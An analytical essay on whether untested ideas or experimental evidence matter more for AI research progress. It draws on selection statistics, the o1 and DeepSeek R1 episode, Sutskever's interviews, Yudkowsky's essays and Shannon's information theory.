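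Whether raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than having ten times as many ideas also depends on the size of the search. Scannell and Bosley consider screens of up to ten million molecules. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average quality of the top choice by 20%. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 increases it by 29%, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 increases it by only about 14%. An AI laboratory choosing among a few hundred proposals should therefore not assume that a small improvement in judgement helps more than ten times as many ideas.

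However, AI researchers, like drug companies, rely on tests that are only proxies for the results they care about. Suppose a judge's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with results in small models, and those results have a correlation of 0.7 with results at scale. If the two sources of error are unrelated, the correlation between the judge's forecasts and results at scale is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. One more step of the same kind would reduce it to 0.34. *Common Selection Scenarios* warns that accuracy collapses in this way over several stages, and that even very large increases in the number of candidates then achieve little.

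Chan describes a shortage of benchmarks in alignment research, so r may be so low there that many more ideas would do little good.

### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, only about one idea in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average. These odds don't apply if a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one.

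A Pareto distribution describes quantities of this kind, such as wealth or the sizes of cities. Suppose the chance that an idea is worth more than x is 1/x², where x is in thousands of dollars and every idea is worth at least $1,000. Half of the ideas are worth less than $1,414, but 1 in 100 is worth more than $10,000 and 1 in 10,000 more than $100,000. For a list of reasonable length, the expected value of the best idea is about

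1.77 × √N

which is $17,700 for 100 ideas and $25,100 for 200. Doubling the list now adds 41%, where under the bell curve it added less than 10%.

Selection accuracy is a correlation, so it is undefined for this distribution, which has infinite variance. Suppose instead that a judge's choice is worth a fixed share of the best idea's value. Raising that share from 50% to 70% increases the expected value by 40%, about as much as doubling the list of ideas. Making the list ten times as long more than triples the expected value, which is more than even a perfect judge could achieve, since raising the share from 50% to 100% only doubles it.

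The original conclusion still fails if few ideas are any good. If nine ideas in ten are worthless and the rest follow the same curve, every expected value is lower, but doubling the list still adds about 41%. The gain from more ideas depends on how much better the best ideas are than the merely good ones. Jones shows that the value of the best draw grows as a power of the number of draws under a Pareto distribution, but only as the square root of the logarithm of that number under a normal one, with other cases in between.

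Nobody knows which curve ideas about AI follow. Published ideas mostly produced small gains when tested, which looks more like the bell curve. But a study of 19 ideas has only a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-10,000 idea, so its results would almost certainly look like this even if such ideas exist. And some ideas, such as the Transformer, have plausibly been worth more than thousands of the modifications that people later proposed to it.

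### Near-duplicates and missing ideas

The formula also assumes that the ideas on the list are unrelated, but real lists contain many similar ideas. If one way of adding long-term memory to a model fails, similar ways will probably fail too. In the extreme case, a list of 100 ideas made up of ten copies of each idea contains only ten different ideas.

Even partial similarity between ideas considerably reduces the gain from choosing among them. If the qualities of any two of the 100 ideas have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all the ideas rest on a shared assumption, a perfect judge gains 1.77 standard deviations by choosing among them, about the same as from 16 unrelated ideas. An imperfect judge loses more, because the ideas now differ less in quality while the judge's errors are as large as before. A judge whose accuracy on unrelated ideas is 0.7 gains only 1.01 standard deviations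 from this list, slightly less than the same judge would gain from 10 unrelated ideas. A researcher with hundreds of ideas may therefore have the equivalent of far fewer unrelated ones, and may gain more from one truly different idea than from another hundred similar ones.

Finally, the list may not contain a good enough idea at all. If each idea independently has a chance p of being good enough, the chance that a list of N has at least one is

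1 − (1 − p)^N

as tsvibt (2022), in *The power of selection*, explains. When p is 10%, a list of ten ideas has nothing that works 35% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing from that list can only pick the least bad failure.

The problem is worse for rarer ideas. Suppose a laboratory needs a kind of idea that comes up once in 1,000. A list of 100 ideas has about a 10% chance of including one, so even a perfect judge will nearly always fail to find one. A list of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A poor judge who recognises such an idea only 30% of the time would find one in about 19% of lists that long, twice as often as the perfect judge with the shorter list. A list needs about 3,000 ideas to have a 95% chance of including one.

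Even this is optimistic if the same few people write the whole list. They may share the same training, tools and beliefs about what can't work, so their three-thousandth idea can miss the same thing as their first. A good judge can still notice that every idea on the list falls short, and the laboratory then knows to look for ideas elsewhere.

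## Why untested ideas are ignored and results are copied

Researchers don't have time to rate every idea on the list, although the formula for picking the best idea assumes that a judge does. Those in Si's study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out a single idea, so someone who did nothing else for 2,000 hours a year could carry out about 19. Most people therefore look at who is proposing an idea, and whether it comes with results, before they think hard about the idea itself.

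An outsider's suggestion also has to compete with suggestions from colleagues. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get computing power in a laboratory of 500 people. The description of a podcast interview with him, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), mentions ranking 300 projects when everyone believes in their own. Colleagues' ideas need results too. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot's engineers strictly tested each change to the model's design before scaling it up. One of them said that "intuition matters, but evidence decides" when choosing training data.

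### Who is speaking

A made-up example illustrates why Gao thinks a visible record of being right matters so much. Suppose 1 author in 20 is unusually good and 30% of their ideas work, compared with 5% for everyone else. An idea from an unknown author then has about a 6% chance of working. If an author has publicly proposed five ideas and three worked, Bayes' rule gives an 86% chance that the author is one of the good ones, and their next idea has a 27% chance of working.

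Readers also need to see the author's failures. Somebody with three successes in 60 attempts is almost certainly not one of the good authors, but a reader who hears only about the successes can't tell.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to whether sharing an idea does harm. He was responding to a proposal that people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it works at scale, among other conditions, and he thought it more useful to ask what someone is about to say, to whom and in what context. In his view, if AI needs another paradigm shift, somebody has probably already proposed the right one, and it hasn't caught on because nobody has shown that it works well, or because it seems implausible or confusing. An unknown person who names the next paradigm is probably doing no harm even if they are right, since people make such claims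 all the time and nobody listens. It might be different if a leader in the field said the same thing in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

Byrnes also mentions people who explain things unusually well, people who control research funding, and people who publish code that gives leading results as soon as somebody runs it. These people have influence for different reasons. A famous scientist's endorsement is evidence that an idea works, a funder can pay for the experiment, and working code saves most of the effort of trying the idea, even if nobody has heard of the programmer. Everyone at a keynote also knows that their rivals have heard the idea, so the talk can start a race even if the speaker's judgement is no better than anyone else's.

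Gao and Byrnes both describe the field from experience, and neither measured how often people take up ideas from unknown authors. Some people, such as specialists who look for obscure ideas, do consider them.

### What a reader learns from each kind of disclosure

| What somebody discloses | What a reader learns | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A bare idea | Somebody thought of it | Whether it works, and nearly all the details |
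| An idea with a small experiment | One version seems to help in one setting | Whether the gain is real and lasts at scale |
| An idea that a trusted researcher endorses | Somebody who may have seen relevant results expects it to work | Whether they are right, and most of the details |
| News that an unnamed method works | The goal is within reach | Which method reached it |
| A full recipe with code | What works, and how to do it | Whether it works in the reader's own system |

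In the earlier examples with a hit rate of 10%, an idea's chance of working rose to 34% if a good judge approved it, 39% if it succeeded in a biased test, and 64% if it succeeded in an unbiased one. A good judge's opinion can therefore be nearly as informative as a biased test.

News that an unnamed method works has a different effect, because it improves the odds for a whole list of ideas at once. Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate methods for reaching a goal worth $100 million. At most one of them works, and each costs $5 million to test. The laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that the list contains a working method and considers the ten equally likely, so each has a 3% chance. The expected return from testing one is therefore $3 million, which is less than the test costs. Even after nine failures, the tenth method would have only about a 4% chance, so the laboratory does better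 to test none of them.

Then a rival announces that it has reached the goal but doesn't explain how. The laboratory now thinks there is an 80% chance that a working method is on its list, or 8% for each of the ten. If it tests them in turn and stops when one works, it will need 6.4 tests on average. These will cost $32 million, against an expected return of $80 million, so a project that wasn't worth attempting now has an expected profit of $48 million. That is about half the $95 million the laboratory would make from the full recipe if it worked first time, even though the announcement didn't reveal the method. If the rival also reveals the general type of its method, and only four of the ten are of that type, the laboratory can spread the 80% over those four, and the expected profit rises to $66 million.

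The announcement is much less useful to a laboratory with a poor list of ideas. If the list has only a 10% chance of containing a working method, testing is still a waste of money. So an existence proof is most useful to people who already have many plausible ideas but don't know which are correct. Gao says capabilities researchers are in that position.

A reader also has to be able to implement the method. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) measured how much AI agents gain from descriptions of a method in varying detail. For each of 19 records from the nanoGPT speedrun, the agents started with the previous record's code and tried to make it faster. If the previous record was ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that reached nine minutes had recovered half of the improvement.

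Without a hint, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 16–26% with a prose description, depending on how it searched for solutions. It recovered 40–43% with pseudocode, which lists a program's steps without exact syntax, and at most 46% with pseudocode, prose and a short mock paper together. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

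Every hint described a change that had worked, so the agents didn't have to choose between good and bad ideas. Even so, a correct idea described in prose helped them little, because they couldn't fill in the details. The agents were models from early 2025, and today's much stronger ones can presumably do more with a rough description. As readers get better at implementation, they depend less on detailed instructions, and knowing that an idea works becomes a larger part of what they need.

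### What o1 revealed

For example, the main ideas behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 were already public when OpenAI announced o1, its own first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* cites work from 2022 on getting models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and STaR, a method from the same year that trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning has led to a correct answer. In February 2024, DeepSeek's researchers had published their rule for scoring each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question.

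But the same literature contained the two ideas that DeepSeek later dropped. DeepSeek had tried one of them, rewarding each step of the reasoning, in its own paper from February.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It attributed the improvement to "large-scale reinforcement learning" on the model's written reasoning, and its charts showed scores rising steadily with more training and more time to think. A competitor could conclude that the general approach worked and that scaling it up would probably bring further gains.

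The announcement of o1 left out the algorithm, the rewards and the training data. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's reasoning but otherwise showed users only a summary, and it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest.

Even well-informed outsiders couldn't work out the rest of the method from the announcement, so they guessed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Nathan Lambert revisited an earlier guess that o1 had received a reward for each step and used a simple search when answering. He now considered the possibility that all the "search" happened during ordinary reinforcement learning. *o1 a technical primer* set out four hypotheses.

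### How DeepSeek got there

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek released a smaller preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, less than twelve weeks after o1. The full R1 followed in January 2025 and solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in DeepSeek's tests, against 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models started repeating themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. A laboratory that could afford only the small models might reasonably have concluded that the idea was wrong.

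Searching through continuations was difficult because text offers vastly more possible moves than chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Rewarding individual steps did help to pick the best of several finished answers, but the benefit didn't justify the extra computing during large-scale training.

### Whether DeepSeek needed o1

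These events fit the idea that o1 showed such a model was possible and DeepSeek then found its own method. But they would look much the same if DeepSeek had already been working toward R1. The company had the scoring rule seven months before o1 was announced, and it had been working on mathematical reasoning.

Taken literally, one sentence in *DeepSeek-R1* means that DeepSeek was already training models to reason in this way before OpenAI announced anything, but the sentence is ambiguous. It says that the team experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. The stated purpose was to use a model that couldn't have been trained on a reasoning model's output, so "prior to the launch" may describe only when Qwen2-Math-7B came out.

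The experiment does help answer another question, whether R1 simply learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek admits that the web pages it used for training included many answers written by those models. But Qwen2-Math-7B came out too early to have learned from o1, and reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications also suggest DeepSeek's recipe didn't need OpenAI's examples, though Tunstall couldn't be completely sure.

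Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on its own reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in the same week as DeepSeek's paper. The two companies may have reached similar results at the same time because o1 prompted both to start this work, or because public research was leading everyone toward it. Dated internal records could settle the question, but DeepSeek hasn't published any. This case therefore can't establish how many months, if any, o1 saved DeepSeek.

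### What others did with R1

The evidence that R1 helped other people is much stronger, because many of them said they were copying it. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several of their projects. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the whole training process in public. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a cheap way to get similar behaviour with TinyZero, and researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried the method on small models in SimpleRL-Reason.

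DeepSeek had released the finished model and described its method, but according to Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, it had left out the training data and the settings for the main training stages. Other teams had to assemble their own problems and work out their own settings, and they still got close to DeepSeek's results within about three months. DeepSeek later filled in many of the settings, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. One of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that the company had "basically showed its hand", but much of the copying had already happened by the time that version was published.

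The quickest way to copy R1 was to train a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same Alibaba model, the result scored only 47.0%. A team with a model of that size would therefore have done better to train it on R1's output than to repeat R1's reinforcement learning.

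DeepSeek's licence allowed this, and many teams did it. Zhang and colleagues report that a project called AM collected 1.4 million examples, largely with R1's help, and reached 72.7% with a model of the same size. Another project, Light-R1, reached 73.0% with about 79,000 examples. LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen examples, using solutions from people and several models, including R1. Some of these scores may be a little too high, since only Light-R1 and LIMO reported properly removing test questions from their training data.

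Newer companies also moved quickly. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025) in November, wrote that some Chinese laboratories with leading models had started building large models only after DeepSeek, and that many companies had taken just six months to roughly match the best open models. R1 was only one of many things they could learn from, so it doesn't fully explain their speed.

### Knowing what doesn't work

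Knowing what failed is also valuable. In the example of the ten methods, suppose somebody from the successful rival names five that failed there and says nothing about the one that worked. Each of the remaining five now has a 16% chance of working. The laboratory needs 3.4 tests on average instead of 6.4, which saves it $15 million.

DeepSeek shared this kind of information when it described its failed attempts. But a failure can also mislead people who hear about it without the details. DeepSeek's first attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model failed, yet its later experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B worked reasonably well, and *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* mentions a replication with a model of the same size that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. It would therefore have been wrong to advise people that the method doesn't work on small models.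 Someone who had seen the original experiments could have better guessed whether the problem was the model's size, its training or something else.

Most failures never appear in a paper, so knowledge of them usually spreads when people change jobs. *DeepSeek-R1* lists five contributors as having left the company, and the description of Chen's interview mentions constant "recruiting raids" on OpenAI. A new employer gets a researcher's skills and also their knowledge of which expensive experiments failed. The researcher can use that knowledge to steer a project away from a dead end in a single meeting, without taking any files.

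In the United States, a company may be able to claim its knowledge of which methods fail as a trade secret. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Its official comment says that the definition of a trade secret includes information with commercial value "from a negative viewpoint", such as lengthy and expensive research which proves that a certain process will not work. The company must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it. DeepSeek could no longer claim the failures it has published as trade secrets.

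Rivals can legally run the same experiments and discover the same failures. The law also generally allows employees to take their ordinary skills and experience to a new job, and these can be hard to separate from an old employer's secrets. A researcher who has developed better taste from a hundred failed experiments can't easily stop using it. Misuse is also hard to prove, because an engineer who uses a secret about a failed method simply avoids that method, whereas a stolen design may show up in a product.

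## When a good idea is the scarce thing

Gao assumes that the long lists of ideas in AI research contain some good ones, and that the hard part is telling which ones. Others think good ideas are so rare that a laboratory can have hundreds of proposals, excellent judges and plenty of computing power and still lack the idea it needs.

### More companies than ideas

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and co-founded OpenAI. He later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion and revealed very little about its work, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked him what AI research would be like if making models bigger stopped being enough.

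Sutskever said that from about 2020 companies had a reliable recipe of putting more data and computing into a larger network. Everyone followed it because it was a low-risk way to invest, and he said the field now has more companies than ideas. He saw some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but he also agreed with a reply he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?"

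Sutskever thinks researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove it, so their small demonstrations convinced nobody. Computing is now plentiful, and proving an idea may not take much of it. AlexNet used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which Sutskever guesses would equal about two of today's. If so few chips could show the promise of such important ideas, many organisations could have run the experiments but lacked the idea.

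Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after people had validated it with more and more computing, and asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI has enough computing to find out, because its rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. He may be right, but he is conceding that SSI has to find out. He described the plan as investigating some promising ideas to "see if they are indeed promising or not." AlexNet's two chips were the computing used for an experiment that worked. The total computing needed to discover what worked would also include what other people used in the same years on ideas they gave up on.

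The Twitter reply also uses "ideas" in two senses, first for proposals of any kind, which are easy to come up with, and then for good proposals, which no one is having. Gao agrees that good ones are hard to come up with. Sutskever's own history also explains why companies tried so few new approaches, even if they had plenty to choose from. A company with a hundred untried proposals would still put most of its money into the recipe with the predictable return.

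Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked how a model could learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Sutskever said he had opinions about a machine learning principle that might make this possible, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He evidently thinks the idea is worth protecting. But Gao's claim does not apply to ideas that someone highly respected backs, and if Sutskever named the principle, he would also be endorsing it. If an unknown researcher had posted the same principle, probably few people would have noticed.

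Patel mentioned DeepSeek's well-documented difficulty in judging a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he expects such learned judgements, which he calls value functions, to prove useful. If he is right, DeepSeek had a good idea and its tests failed to show that. An outsider has to weigh Sutskever's record against DeepSeek's experiments, and can't settle the matter by thinking about the idea.

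Sutskever's emphasis may have changed. In an earlier interview, when Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel titled one part "New ideas are overrated" (*Ilya Sutskever*).

### Who gains when people give ideas away

Malina, Guzey and Aschenbrenner argue in *Ideas not mattering is a psyop* that people who say ideas don't matter often have something to gain. An investor, or a founder who can quickly assemble a team, can profit from any good idea they hear, so they benefit when everyone shares ideas freely. Someone with a good idea but no team needs a head start and so has reason to keep the idea quiet. Powerful people also tend to have little time to think and few subordinates who will criticise them, so they depend more on other people's ideas.

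Gao worked at OpenAI, and a leading AI laboratory is in much the same position as the experienced founder. But a motive for making a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false. Chan, who had worked at alignment organisations, agreed with Gao, and OpenAI's interests don't explain Chan's agreement.

Malina and colleagues make a better argument about how people misread failure. Suppose that in 1993 an online shop had a 10% chance of success if it started with books and a 1% chance if it started with cat toys. Out of 100 shops of each kind, 10 bookshops and 1 cat toy shop would succeed. Someone who studied the failures would find 90 shops with the good idea and 99 with the bad one, and might conclude that the choice of idea hardly mattered, even though the good idea made success ten times as likely.

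The same mistake is possible in AI research. A good method can fail because of a bug, a bad setting or a model that is too small, so a long record of failures doesn't show that the ideas behind them were equally poor. But in the example, a founder who can't tell whether books or cat toys are the better idea gains from the better one only if they happen to choose it.

The essay's third argument is that good execution is largely made up of good ideas. Everyone knew that a search engine would be useful, but large companies did not think of PageRank, Google's rule for ranking pages by the links between them. Stephen Malina at first thought the audio app Clubhouse was obvious. When Guzey pressed him, he realised that he would never have come up with its system of rooms, raised hands and invitations to the stage.

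These are good examples of scarce ideas, but not of high-level ones. PageRank is an exact method that a programmer can implement. The corresponding high-level idea is something like "rank pages by how important they are", and its usefulness depends almost entirely on how someone works out the details. The essay therefore supports Gao more than its title suggests.

Malina and colleagues also report that their friends are desperate for ideas and that few founders find anything worthwhile. They print an objection from a reader, Gopal Kotecha, who thinks waiting for the right idea is the wrong approach. Kotecha had told a medical colleague to start a company, and the colleague replied that he just needed the right idea. Kotecha thinks people get good ideas by working on a problem, seeing where others struggle and refining a first attempt. If AI research works the same way, good ideas will mostly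 come from people already running experiments, who will know more than a bare proposal conveys.

### How much work goes into naming a hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, has argued that choosing which hypothesis to consider takes more evidence than confirming it. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) tells a story in which someone asked Einstein what he would do if the astronomer Arthur Eddington's observations contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds, because picking the right equations out of a vast number of possible ones already took most of the evidence Einstein needed to believe them.

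The argument is easy to put into numbers. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true. Picking one hypothesis out of N equally likely candidates takes about log₂ N bits, which is 27 bits for 100 million candidates. A test result provides

bits = log₂(chance of the result if the idea works / chance of the result if it doesn't)

so passing a test that detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of useless ones is worth log₂(0.80 / 0.05), or 4 bits.

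Suppose that one in a million conceivable changes to a training method would help, but that one in ten of the changes competent researchers propose would.

| Stage | Odds that the idea works | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Any conceivable change | 1 to 999,999 | |
| A competent researcher's proposal | 1 to 9 | 16.8 |
| After passing one test | 16 to 9 | 4 |
| After passing a second, independent test | 256 to 9 | 4 |

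By the end, the idea has about a 97% chance of working, and two thirds of the evidence came before anyone ran an experiment. By this measure, the proposal is the larger part of the achievement, which is the opposite of Gao's view.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to how much money they cost to obtain. Most of the first 16.8 bits come from knowledge that everyone in the field has. Researchers use it without noticing to rule out a huge number of useless changes, such as painting the chips green. If a laboratory's own proposals already have a 1 in 10 chance, it gains none of those bits from a stranger's proposal with the same chance. The last few bits may cost millions of dollars, because they can require large training runs. For Patel's 50 ideas, only those last bits are missing. If exactly one idea is good, finding it takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and an idea that passes a single test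 still has only a 25% chance of being the right one.

Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), supports Gao more directly. In its example, the police in a town of a million people have no clues about a murder, and a detective suggests that they consider whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. Anyone else in town might equally have done it, so the police would be wrong to investigate Snodgrass just because somebody said his name. Naming him supplies 20 bits of information only if the detective had evidence for choosing him. An idea that its author chose for good reasons can look to a reader just like one that its author happened to think of, and a busy reader will usually assume the author just happened to think of it.

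Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the reader would never have thought of the idea. Suppose there are ten million candidate ideas, and a laboratory has no reason to prefer any of them. Someone with good reasons then names one, raising its chance of being right to 1%. That gives the laboratory nearly 17 bits of information it didn't have. The idea will still probably fail, but testing it with six small training runs, at a total cost of $1,536, is justified if success would be worth more than about $154,000. The laboratory needs some way to recognise that the reasons are good, but it may only have to read them, which is much less work than testing ten million ideas.

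### Would somebody else have found information theory?

A few ideas have created whole fields. In a LessWrong discussion of secrecy about AI ideas, one commenter gave the examples of quantum mechanics, general relativity, information theory and training very deep neural networks by gradient descent. Each idea is compact compared with the work that followed. That work needs many skilled people, but they can divide it up because the central idea makes clear what needs to be done. If AI depends on ideas like these, someone could leak one in a few sentences, and the many capable researchers in the field could do the rest.

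A second commenter answered that most of science is applying ideas. Biologists took a long time to work out the implications of Darwin's theory of evolution. Steelmakers improved their methods long before they had a theory of steel, and deep learning advanced largely through more computing power and data while theory lagged. The first commenter replied that nobody can apply a theory before someone has thought of it.

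The discussion then turned to Claude Shannon, who published his theory of information in 1948. People had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of equipment. Shannon showed that every communication channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, and that people can send any message through it almost without error if they stay below that capacity. For a channel that flips each binary digit with probability p, the capacity per digit is

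C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the channel flips 10% of digits, C is 0.53. By Shannon's theorem, a long message can then be sent with as few errors as the sender likes, using only about 1.9 transmitted digits for each digit of content. The obvious method, sending every digit three times and taking the majority, still gets 2.8% of the message's digits wrong. Before Shannon, engineers had little reason to suspect that a much better method was possible.

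One commenter thought that nobody else had been close to Shannon's information theory. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* also argues this, saying that the nearest earlier work was 20 years old and had none of the core ideas. According to a book review in Inference, Harry Nyquist, Ralph Hartley and others had mostly treated all symbols as equally likely, whereas Shannon built the theory on probability. The transistor also came from Bell Labs, but even its inventors believed someone else would soon have found it, according to the historian Jon Gertner, whom Utley quotes in *Join The Claude Shannon Fan Club*. Gertner thought this would have taken "a couple of years, at most" and considered Shannon's ideas a rare exception.

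Another commenter accepted that the theory might have been a major advance but doubted that it had made anything practical happen much earlier. Telegraph operators could correct a garbled word from its context, but that doesn't work for encrypted messages, where one wrong letter can make the text meaningless. Shannon worked on cryptography during the war, so he may have been one of the first hundred people to face the modern form of the error-correction problem. As digital computers spread, many other engineers would have faced it too, and a clever one could have worked out a simple error-correcting code by hand.

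The codes came soon after the theory. Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but did not provide an efficient one. *Hamming's Code* (Kun, 2015) explains that Marcel Golay found one in 1949, in a one-page paper, and that Richard Hamming followed in 1950 with a simpler and larger family. One of Hamming's codes adds three check digits to every four digits of content and can correct any single error among the seven. Shannon's defender pointed out that Hamming shared an office with Shannon, and that nobody had produced anything comparable in a century of telegraphy. The defender added that a transatlantic cable was so slow and expensive that five minutes of encoding by hand would often have been worth it. The sceptic thought that until machines could do the encoding, it was easier to send a message twice.

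The timing fits both explanations, because Shannon's theory and practical digital computers arrived within a few years of each other. The lack of a rival discovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could discover the theory independently after Shannon published it in 1948. The remaining evidence is that several groups were visibly working towards the transistor, while no comparable group was working towards information theory. The commenters came close to agreeing that this was because everybody could see that a better amplifier would be useful, but hardly anyone had noticed that there was a general problem about information to solve.

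Shannon's work is a good example of a scarce idea, but he published it as theorems with proofs rather than as a high-level idea. Mathematicians could therefore check that it was correct without building anything. Telling telephone engineers in 1938 only that all information is one kind of thing would have given them little reason to believe it and no way to use it.

### Parts for a rocket

Gao says researchers ignore ideas without strong experimental evidence. Steven Byrnes, who thinks AI will need another paradigm shift, argues that this would screen out some of the most important ones. He imagines a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. Early rockets would fly much worse than the aircraft, and for years they wouldn't fly at all because nobody had invented the right fuel. Inventing the fuel would be essential progress, but it wouldn't make any aircraft faster. His real example is neuroscience,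 where theorists work in obscurity on models of the brain that do nothing impressive, yet he thinks a full understanding of the brain would be enough to build transformative AI.

Suppose an idea starts with a 10% chance of being good, and a test wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas. If the test detects 80% of good ideas, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the idea is tested as part of an unfinished system, the test may detect only 10% of good ideas. A failure then lowers the chance only to 9.5%, so it is hardly any evidence against the idea.

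The history of neural networks gives this argument some support. According to Sutskever, researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but too little computing power, so the ideas looked unimpressive in the small demonstrations they could run. DeepSeek had a milder version of this experience when its reasoning method did little for small models and then worked on larger ones.

Byrnes also expects the few people building the rocket to read differently from most people. In another version of the analogy, the public follows news about ever faster trains while the pioneer searches the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles. Because the pioneer already knows what is missing, a useful paper doesn't need publicity or impressive results to get his attention. An alignment researcher who had defended the view that nobody cares about such work found this persuasive, and conceded that a pioneer could probably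 recognise the right theory after a few days' study, without a flashy demonstration.

If a failed test is only weak evidence against an idea that can't work until other pieces exist, it is equally weak evidence against a useless idea, and there may be many more useless ones. A pioneer therefore needs a reason other than results to carry on. Sutskever relies on what he calls a top-down belief, based on beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain. He says it sustains a researcher when an experiment fails, because a bug may have caused the failure. Such a belief would have helped anyone who persisted with neural networks in the 1990s, but it would also have kept other people working just as long on ideas that never worked.

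Byrnes's pioneers also differ from the readers Gao describes. They have already chosen a direction and know roughly which part they need, so they can judge a candidate idea much better than someone without that context. They are an exception to the rule that people ignore untested ideas. There are very few such readers, but an idea needs to reach only one of them if that person is close to finishing the rocket.

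### Attention to ideas that are already public

Leake's argument that drawing attention to a known idea can do harm is another reason to think an idea alone can matter. Researchers can't use an idea they have never heard of or have forgotten, even if it was published years ago, and they are more likely to miss or forget one when the literature is large. Karpathy's switch to the ClimbMix text collection is a small example. The collection was already public, and Karpathy had been trying others when a user recommended it.

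The effect of drawing attention to an idea depends on what the reader would otherwise have done. Suppose a team knows of 1,000 ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, and can test 20 a year. It expects one success a year. If a post persuades the team to test one of these ideas next, another idea has to wait, and the team still expects one success a year.

The expected number of successes rises if the person drawing attention to an idea chooses well. If 27% of the ideas they recommend work, one recommendation raises that number from 1 to 1.22. In this case the team has gained some knowledge of which ideas are correct, which Gao says is valuable. The user who recommended ClimbMix had seen it help.

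Leake's worry still holds in one case, when the idea would lead to something especially dangerous. If the team drops a safer idea to pursue this one, its number of successes stays the same, but one of them is now more likely to be the harmful one. This matters more when the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. It is then also harder for an author to dismiss the risk by pointing out that most ideas lead nowhere.

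### Agents with experiments but without the idea

Experimenters can test some of this with AI agents, because they can control much of what the agents know and how many experiments they run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the human method. They had ample resources for experiments, but Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully succeed either.

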